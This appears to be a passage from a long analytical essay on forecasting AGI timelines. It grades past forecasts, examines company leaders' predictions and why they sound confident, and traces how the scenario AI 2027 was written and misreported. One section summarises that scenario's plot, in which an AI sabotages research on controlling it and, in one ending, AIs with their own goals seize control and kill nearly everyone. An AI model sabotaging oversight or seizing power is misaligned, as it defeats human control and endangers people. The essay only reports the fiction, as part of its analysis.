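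Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would continue on its faster 2024 trend or return to the earlier, slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so it helps to convert them to odds. FrontierMath's rise from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40% at the end multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 33, and its rise to 94% by the following September multiplied them by about another 24. After the 40% score, a forecast of another 38 percentage points a year would have been much too slow, while a forecast that the odds would keep multiplying would have been roughly right.

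Todd's review probably overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because he did it in October. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can fail months early, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. For instance, his own guess of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scored ten forecasts five months early, has the same problem. Its author also went back to a forecast about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal. That forecast had seemed clearly wrong, but the result turned out to be more ambiguous than expected.

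Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They were too low on tests of computer use (a forecast of 60% against a result of 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems (88% against 80.9%).

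These forecasters were unusual in that an AI newsletter had recruited most of them and half expected HLMI by 2030. They still underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it came to $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, but tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, still gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public worry about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

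### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gave figures for particular months. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, calculates the pace of real progress on each figure as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. It puts the overall pace at about 65%.

The scenario's period of explosive progress begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved their adjusted date to mid-2028.

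The 65% depends on some debatable choices. It comes from grouping the predictions by subject and averaging the groups. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grouping was meant to keep computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, from counting too heavily.

A single prediction could get two different grades, depending on what it was compared with. AI's time horizon on coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph they had shared in 2025. Readers who had seen only the graph would reasonably call the prediction a miss.

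The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. According to a later reply from the project on the AI blog Second Thoughts, revenue had pulled further ahead and valuations were back on trend.

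An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found reality only about one month behind the scenario. Because the scenario was less than six months old at the time, that result is closer to the 65% figure than it sounds. A commenter pointed out that if a prediction made in April for August comes true in late September, progress is about 20–25% slower than predicted.

By October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70–90%. METR then published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if the estimate is right, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Few specialists expected this. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15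 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Naam, a critic, used different data and found the scenario far less accurate. In figures from inside AI companies, AI completes real tasks with 80% reliability only if they would take a person no more than about 9 minutes (at Google) or 16 minutes (at OpenAI). By that measure, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long. Naam's comparison is a fair test of whether AI can do the messy work of a research company, but a less fair test of the scenario's time horizons, because its authors had tied those to METR's benchmark and acknowledged that real work might give different results.

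### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has a shortage.

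Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes. He had assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if scans could be read faster, but hospitals ordered more scans as scans became cheaper. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then order twice as many scans, they need just as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people.

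His original claim was that deep learning would do better than radiologists at reading scans. That claim about capability could be true of many kinds of scan even while the profession keeps growing, so the headcount alone doesn't refute it. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong however one reads the forecast.

Elon Musk's forecasts for 2025 were wrong. Asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). He later said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* adds that he was "100%" sure AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. A forecast made with 100% confidence leaves no room for error, so a single miss would show that he was overconfident.

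In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish and the Ledger both treat this as a failed prediction. As they report it, he didn't specify whose code he meant, which matters because an AI company that uses its own tools all day could reach 90% years before a bank does.

### How the choice of predictions changes the verdict

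In its issue of 4 September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 forecasts, of which five had been settled and one had come true. Five cases are too few to establish a 20% success rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They are also far from random, because the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, and a prediction usually gets attention by being bold. The list also changes, and had 12 entries three weeks earlier.

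The one success is a prediction the site credits to Yudkowsky, that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site bases this on a bet he made with Paul Christiano. But Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16%, while Christiano gave it less than 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, but he hadn't said that it would happen.

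Hedged claims can fail in the same way. The site counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, though he wrote only that "we may see" it. The AI Futures Project looked at the same year and much the same products, and rated a similar prediction in *AI 2027*, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", as fairly accurate.

The table shows how the verdict changes with the predictions:

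| Grader | What it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | Five loud public claims | Four came too early |
| Todd | His own five formal forecasts | Three fell within his ranges and two were too slow |
| Epoch AI | The median of 421 people on five benchmarks | Two about right, two too low, one too high |
| AI Futures Project | Its own figures for 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |

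People can quote the top row to argue that AI is overhyped, or Todd to argue the opposite. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of people worried about AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". Much of Mock's complaint concerns politics, where these forecasters may well have done worse than they did on benchmarks. But the passage doesn't list or score the predictions, so readers can't check his claim.

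### From benchmarks to AGI

Epoch AI's survey asked the same people for benchmark forecasts and for when they expected HLMI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Clearly better accuracy in one group would have been some evidence for its timeline, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The slight advantage of people with longer timelines was not statistically significant.

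Epoch AI compares Lifland with Erdil, who expects full automation much later. Erdil treats high benchmark scores as weaker evidence that AGI is close than Lifland does, so his view is compatible with a year in which AI beats every benchmark forecast. Hinton made the kind of mistake Erdil warns about when he treated one measurable part of a job as the whole job.

Better evidence would come from questions on which the two sides expect different answers, such as how much AI earns and how long a task it can finish in a real company. So far the results are mixed. Revenue has grown faster than even the optimists expected, but the task lengths Naam reports are much shorter than those measured on benchmarks.

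Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't necessarily carry over to forecasting AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, and the AIs did significantly worse. A human superforecaster with an excellent record on elections might have the same trouble with AGI.

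Todd's rule for company leaders' predictions has a similar limit. Multiplying the time they predict by one to three has worked for claims about the next six months. Applied to Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, the rule gives a range from early 2027 to about early 2031. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested the rule on predictions that far ahead or on anything as hard as AGI.

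### Whether past failures give a base rate

The failure of every prediction of human-level AI so far is a poor reason to think the next one will probably fail too. The same argument would be just as strong on the day before AGI arrived, because every deadline that had passed by then would count as a failure. The number of failures mostly reflects how many people made early predictions.

Seventy years without AGI are still some evidence. One crude way to use them is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely and then updates on the failures. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

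m / (n + m + 1)

With 70 years since Dartmouth and ten years to come, this is 10/81, or about 12%.

But years may not be the right unit for counting attempts, because far more people and money go into AI now than in 1960. If the next ten years bring as much research effort as the previous seventy, counting units of effort instead of years makes *m* equal to *n*, and the chance rises to about 50%. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy worked through many versions of this calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and settled on about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The range is wide because we can't tell from history which unit is right.

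If the old pattern of "always twenty years away" still held, each new survey would give about the same wait as the last. In AI Impacts' surveys, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years in 2016 and 18 years in 2024. Researchers may still be wrong, but the predicted date is no longer moving later. Because 18 years falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, a shorter wait in the next survey would be stronger evidence that the pattern has ended than another 18 years would.

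## Who makes confident predictions and how they spread

Few people read expert surveys or download timeline models. Most AGI dates the public hears come from the heads of AI companies, through news stories that quote a sentence or two from an interview.

### What the company leaders have said

Many of the best-known predicted dates for AGI come from four men: Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The table draws on their own essays and interviews where possible, and on a World Economic Forum transcript of a panel at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis's other statements come from Fortune (2025), Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Two statements by Altman and Musk come from the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

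| Speaker and date | Forecast and hedge | What would arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "As early as 2026", but it could take much longer | Powerful AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "Most likely" 2026–2027 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* |
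| Amodei, January 2026 | Not "that far off" 2026–27; it could take a few years, but hardly longer | AI that can do everything a person can, at Nobel level in many fields | World Economic Forum |
| Altman, September 2024 | Possibly in "a few thousand days", maybe longer | Superintelligence | *The Intelligence Age* |
| Altman, February 2026 | Possibly within two years | Superintelligence or AGI (the report treats them as one) | NDTV |
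| Hassabis, March 2025 | Likely in five to ten years | AGI | Fortune |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade; one or two ingredients may be missing | AI with all human cognitive abilities | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | AGI | Axios |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI | Tom's Guide |
| Musk, April 2024 | "Probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest person | NDTV |
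| Musk, January 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any person | Davos interview |

Altman now predicts an earlier date than he did in September 2024. His estimate then was "a few thousand days", which gives a range from spring 2030 to the end of 2032 if it means 2,000 to 3,000 days. His 2026 remark implies early 2028. Musk has pushed his predicted date back by about a year and a half.

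Amodei and Hassabis disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because Hassabis sets a higher bar for it. At Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because people can check the answers, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it. He also thinks AGI must be able to come up with new questions and theories, which he considers much harder than solving existing problems. Amodei expected AI that codes well to speed up the development of its successors, though he conceded that making chips and training models would still take time.

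### One interview, many headlines

The reports that Hassabis shortened his estimate in October 2026 are all based on one profile in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, published on 21 October. The English-language reports quote him saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but they give the range of two to three years without quoting him.

Demis Hassabis probably did shorten his forecast, because his statements had been moving that way all year. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he put it three to five years away, give or take a year. His starting point is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. According to Tom's Guide, he said five to ten years in December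 2025, which puts the end of 2030 at the early edge of the range. A month later at Davos, he stood by a forecast whose median was the end of 2030.

The shift is also smaller than it sounds. A forecast of three to five years made in June 2026 means mid-2029 to mid-2031, and one of two to three years made in October means late 2028 to late 2029. The middle of the range moved about 14 months earlier.

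Headline writers then chose the early end of the range, though only the last ten weeks of 2028 fall within it. Tom's Guide has "by 2028" and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) has "as early as 2028". Reports also give different versions of Hassabis's example of what AGI should be able to do, though he may have used both. In The Free Press Journal, an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI with the knowledge of 1901 has to match Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

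News outlets also repeat old forecasts as if they were current. In May 2026, NDTV reported that Musk expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did, possibly within the next two years. It based this on a quotation from 2024, and those two years had already passed.

### Why leaders might sound so sure

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal research, so they may know things that outsiders don't. Amodei told the Davos audience that some of his engineers no longer write code themselves, and that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. If inside knowledge explains the leaders' confidence, they should predict the next few months best, and outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs once the models are released. Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most outsiders were too cautious, fits this fairly well. But inside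 knowledge is weak support for a date three years away, because leaders can't yet see the models that will exist then.

Confidence can also come from a general view of history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about AGI is mostly about how technology changes over the long run and much less about the technology itself. The historian Henry Adams, for example, started from the growth of coal extraction in 1904 and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the singularity was more certain than the technical steps that would lead to it. The paper's argument has some merit but goes too far, because whether AI can complete a month-long project is a technical question, and evidence about it has changed many forecasts.

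At least some of the leaders seem to believe what they say. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He recalled that investors were confused, "but we really meant it", and that the founders took no salary (McDowell, 2026). He gave this account long after the company succeeded, so his co-founder Shane Legg is a better example. Fortune reports that Legg has for decades given 2028 as his median for AGI, so he cannot have chosen the date to suit today's investors.

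A laboratory could look confident because of who chooses to work there, even if nobody there had learned anything new or exaggerated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 qualified researchers expect AGI within ten years, and half of them join AI laboratories, along with a tenth of the other 800. The laboratories then employ 180 of these researchers, and 100 of them, or 56%, expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the field. Founders are likely to be even less typical, since people who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it.

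Short timelines also help companies raise money and hire. An investor who expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to buy shares now, and a graduate who expects the same may join a company instead of doing a doctorate. If these motives shape the dates, we would expect leaders to give earlier dates before funding rounds and hiring drives, and more cautious ones in documents that could get them sued, such as a share prospectus. Anthropic sounded surer of its March 2025 prediction in its blog post than in its submission to the US government, which hints at this kind of difference.

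The same fact about a forecaster can often suggest both inside knowledge and a sales motive. 澎湃新闻 attributes Hassabis's new estimate partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. He may have learned something there about how quickly AI can do science, but the company also benefits when people expect a lot from AI. Exame reports that in August he gave up daily management of DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This makes a sales motive slightly less likely, though he still works for Alphabet.

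Hassabis has openly described a policy motive for his wording. In May 2026 he ended a Google event by saying humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative", partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. Semafor reports that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that he also wanted to be "authentic" about his views. He was explaining his choice of words, and didn't say he had changed a predicted date to create urgency.

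A survey could help separate these explanations by asking researchers for their timelines when they accept a job at an AI company, a year later, and after they have left and sold their shares. If selection is the main cause, new recruits will already have short timelines and won't change them much. If inside knowledge is the cause, their timelines will shorten after they join and stay short after they leave. If money is the cause, their timelines will shorten after they join and lengthen after they sell their shares. Testing whether leaders sincerely believe their predictions would require different evidence, such as whether they give their boards the same dates they give reporters.

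Sceptics have incentives too. A researcher who works on a rival approach gains if funders think current methods are about to stall, and a well-known critic has a reputation, and perhaps a book, that depends on AI falling short of expectations. A company that wants light regulation may prefer legislators to think AGI is remote. Fisher and Severini show that people on each side of the AI debate readily question the other side's motives. The investor Marc Andreessen says that some who warn about AI are opportunists who want regulation to protect their companies from competition, while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to an authoritarian ideology. Even if these accusations are all true, we can't use them to work out when AGI will arrive.

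### Deference cascades

Suppose Ana studies the evidence for months and settles on a median of 2031. Four friends who trust her adopt her date. A journalist who asks all five will find complete agreement, but the friends' answers add no evidence to Ana's.

If each person's estimate is typically off by ten years, averaging five independent estimates cuts the typical error to 10/√5, or about 4.5 years. Averaging Ana's estimate with four copies leaves it at ten. Most people copy only partly, and the number of independent opinions that a group of *n* people is worth is then

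n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, five people are worth 1.7 independent opinions and a thousand are worth just under two. The problem gets worse if Ana hears that four other people have arrived at 2031 and becomes more confident, since she is then counting her own opinion as evidence for itself. This is a deference cascade.

A reader who saw all five news stories about Hassabis would have learned about only one interview. Forecasters also copy, but less openly. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

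It is usually sensible for an individual to defer to people who know more, but this causes problems when forecasts are combined. Suppose three forecasters would independently predict AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, an average of 2040. If the second and third defer to the first by moving halfway towards 2030, the three publish 2030, 2035 and 2040. The average is now 2035 and the range has shrunk from 20 years to 10, although nobody has found any new evidence. The first forecaster's view now has two thirds of the weight in the average.

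Forecasters can fix this by each publishing two figures, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. The third forecaster would write, "My own estimate is 2050, but after listening to colleagues I plan around 2040." Anyone combining forecasts can then use the first figure, while she uses the second for her own decisions. The AI Futures Project came close to this when it published one of Kokotajlo's doubling times before and after he adjusted it, partly in deference to colleagues. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how much deference changed the figure.

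Nobody can separate the two figures perfectly. A researcher who has discussed AI with the same people for ten years doesn't know what she would have thought without them. But even a rough attempt would help, because readers usually can't tell now whether ten similar forecasts come from ten separate analyses or from a single one.

### The "deep hype" account

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect its development. In their account, researchers promise a capability, and funders and companies plan around it. The researchers are then obliged to deliver, and rivals join in because they fear being left behind. The sociologist Jens Beckert adds that investors cannot calculate the odds of something unprecedented, so they rely on a story about the future and act as if it were true.

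Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived, because customers soon find out whether the product works. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now, and attention and money can keep flowing. Because AGI could be used for almost anything, its promoters can switch to another application if one disappoints, which the makers of a more specialised product cannot do. Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capital a central role because it funds companies that may not make a profit for years, and so depends on persuasive stories about distant markets.

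This explains some of the behaviour well, especially the vague definitions. A Redwood Research author needed a long essay to make Anthropic's prediction testable, and Altman, who runs a company founded to build AGI, has called the term poorly defined.

The dates fit the theory less well. Musk named 2025, Amodei named 2026–27, and Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029. Someone who wanted a promise that nobody could check would choose a later year. A promoter would probably also push the date back as it approached, as Musk has done, but Hassabis has moved his earlier.

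Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that deep hype serves a political programme that treats regulation as obsolete. Yet Amodei warned at Davos against racing ahead without guardrails, and Hassabis called at Stanford for "smart regulation", although in October he also said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". A defender of the theory could count calls for safety as evidence for it, because they let companies pose as guardians of humanity, which the paper describes as part of the pattern. But if both support for regulation and opposition to it count as evidence for the theory, statements about regulation can't be used to test it.

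The paper is theoretical, by its own description, and is based on statements and documents from AGI leaders. These are evidence of how leaders talk, but not of how much investment their talk produced or whether they are wrong about AGI. Hype does not show that a technology will fail. The internet changed commerce even though investors lost fortunes on overhyped internet companies in the late 1990s.

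### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI might affect when AGI arrives, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues illustrate it with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers began to plan products around the trend, and the industry's official roadmaps used it as a baseline. Companies designing chips for the expected improvement needed suppliers to have the right machines ready on time, and the suppliers could invest because they expected their customers to keep to the same schedule. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

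An AGI date is much less useful to engineers, because a supplier can't use it to work out what to build by next year. It could still speed up AGI development through competition. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AGI will transform society feel pressure to build it first. A company that expects its rival to succeed by 2028 will spend more and hire faster, which may make AGI arrive sooner.

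Forecasts can also slow AI down if they make people cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030. She puts the chance at 64% if governments don't intervene and 24% if they do, and thinks intervention is 10% likely (0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 24% = 60%). Her forecast alarms legislators, and intervention becomes 30% likely. The chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 24%, or 52%. If the forecast also attracts investors, and their money raises the chance without intervention from 64% to 70%, the overall chance is about 56%. Whether publishing a forecast brings AGI closer depends on whether investors or legislators react more strongly.

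A forecast may fail because people believed it, which makes forecasters harder to grade and gives them an excuse for being wrong. Anyone who claims that a warning delayed AGI should therefore be able to name the rule or decision that caused the delay.

The size of these effects is unknown. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent, but they don't measure either effect. The 2024 wargames on AGI lead times are closer to an experiment, though the players were not making real policy. The evidence on careers is mostly anecdotal. For example, Toby Ord used to think there was too little time left to write another book, but later decided he was wrong.

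Fisher and Severini describe a clearer case of experts influencing policy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement by prominent AI researchers and executives warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. He also presented it as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided. But the statement was about risk and gave no date, so we can't tell from this case how a predicted timeline would have affected policy.

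The effect of timelines is hard to measure because forecasts and investment both respond to progress in AI. When a powerful new model comes out, forecasters shorten their timelines and investors buy shares, even if neither group pays attention to the other. A researcher would need a forecast published at a time unrelated to technical news. AI Impacts may have provided one by accident when it published its latest survey 21 months after collecting the answers. The answers could not reflect AI progress since then, so if people who saw the results changed their job applications or investments noticeably more than similar people who didn't, the forecast itself would be a plausible cause.

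## How AI 2027 was written, reported and revised

The title of *AI 2027* contains the best-known AGI date from outside the AI companies. When the AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025, its lead author's median forecast was already 2028, and his colleagues' medians were generally later. Nine months after publication, newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped by several years, a conclusion they reached mostly by comparing different kinds of figures.

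### What the scenario depicts

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI gets steadily better at programming during 2025 and 2026. Lifland, one of the authors, summarises the rest of the plot in an interview on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In early 2027 the AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals it. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up AI research, and about a year after automating coding, it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging research on how to control it. Somebody resigns and leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

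AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AIs with their own goals are running almost everything by 2030, and they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. If it votes to slow down, the company gains a few months and builds an AI that does what people want, though a small group may end up with most of the power. The authors wrote the second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

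### How 2027 became the year

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The team set the story in 2027 because that was then the median forecast for AGI of Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project. Lifland's median was 2038. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants played governments and AI companies. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

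The forecasts changed while the team was writing AI 2027. In February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his median back to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. Lifland had meanwhile moved his forward to 2031. These dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

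The story stayed in 2027 partly because moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, Lifland told the podcast, though the team could easily adjust its figures for computing power. In his launch-day announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander also admitted that the year would be "annoying to change". He added that 2027 was still the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland has since explained that the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view and not a compromise, though he thinks it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

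A careful story can reach AGI before its authors' medians partly because it leaves out surprises that would cause delays. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of getting through the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 without a surprise is 0.97^33, or about 37%. A writer who picks the most likely event each month therefore describes a world with fewer surprises than we should expect. Many of the possible surprises, such as a war over Taiwan or strict regulation, would delay AGI. A median allows for those delays, so it falls later than the date in a story without them. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

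Readers could find most of this out on the day of publication if they looked. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", or about a one-in-five chance that AI progresses at least that quickly. In their first footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their median was somewhat later than the scenario's date and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". But in the sentence with that footnote they called the scenario their "best guess", and in the introduction they gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". A commenter under *Thoughts on AI 2027* noticed that nobody involved, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect things to go as fast as depicted. Someone, apparently Jurkovic, replied with a median in the second half of 2028.

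The title therefore left out the range of years each author thought possible and the disagreement between authors. The team also lost confidence in the plot before the end of 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, its tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". AGI and superintelligence both come later in the story.

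### Who read it

The scenario got more attention than the team had expected. Lifland put the reaction at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it and that it drew attention from AI researchers and the media. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the tabletop exercise. This shows that the scenario reached influential people, but not whether its date changed any of their decisions.

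Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers to warn about AI's risks, recommended the scenario but noted that "nobody has a crystal ball". Gary Marcus, whom the authors thank for reviewing the text, called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Lifland was pleased that some readers who disagreed with the scenario still thought it worth reading, but disappointed that so little good work built on it, even though the team had offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

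He also said the name was partly why people focused on the timeline more than the team had expected. Some readers fixated on the exact year 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

### The reported delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". He gave his own as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the team added a note to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year (the mode). At the end of December it released its new timelines model, and in early January the press reported a delay.

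The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had moved from late 2027 to 2034, but described this as a delay of about three years. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. TechCentral.ie repeated the 2034 date.

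The AI Futures Project published its corrections later that month. It objected first that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied the authors were confident about 2027. Inc's headline claimed that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in AI 2027 that happens only in the worse of its two endings, and in 2030.

The second error was statistical. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had all compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters, a single run in which every input takes its median value. Such a run can give a date quite different from the median of all the model's runs. Suppose the wait for an automated coder is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12 years, and the further wait for superintelligence is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 8 years, regardless of the first wait. A run with both medians gives 4 + 2, or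 6 years. But the nine possible totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 20 years, and their median is 10, because one long wait is enough to make the total long.

Lifland's own median dates were also further apart than his median estimate of the time between them. In the interview, which he recorded before the April 2026 update, his medians were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

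The same four newspapers also presented Lifland's results as Kokotajlo's view. The new model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default. A note beside the charts identified the settings as his, but Kokotajlo was the better-known author. The team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. The 2034 date in the news stories appears to be the original default's date for superintelligence, so it wasn't Kokotajlo's forecast. It wasn't Lifland's median either, which he put at about 2036.

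Comparing each figure with an earlier one of the same kind gives a much smaller delay:

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories: the scenario's year for superintelligence and the new model's default | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
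| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years later |

(Where the record gives only a year, the changes assume the middle of it, as the AI Futures Project does.)

The newspapers were right that the authors now expected AGI later, but the authors were partly responsible for the confusion about how much later. They concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a journalist would have had trouble finding comparable figures. The newspapers' mistake about confidence is harder to excuse, because the Independent itself quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

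### The medians from 2024 to 2026

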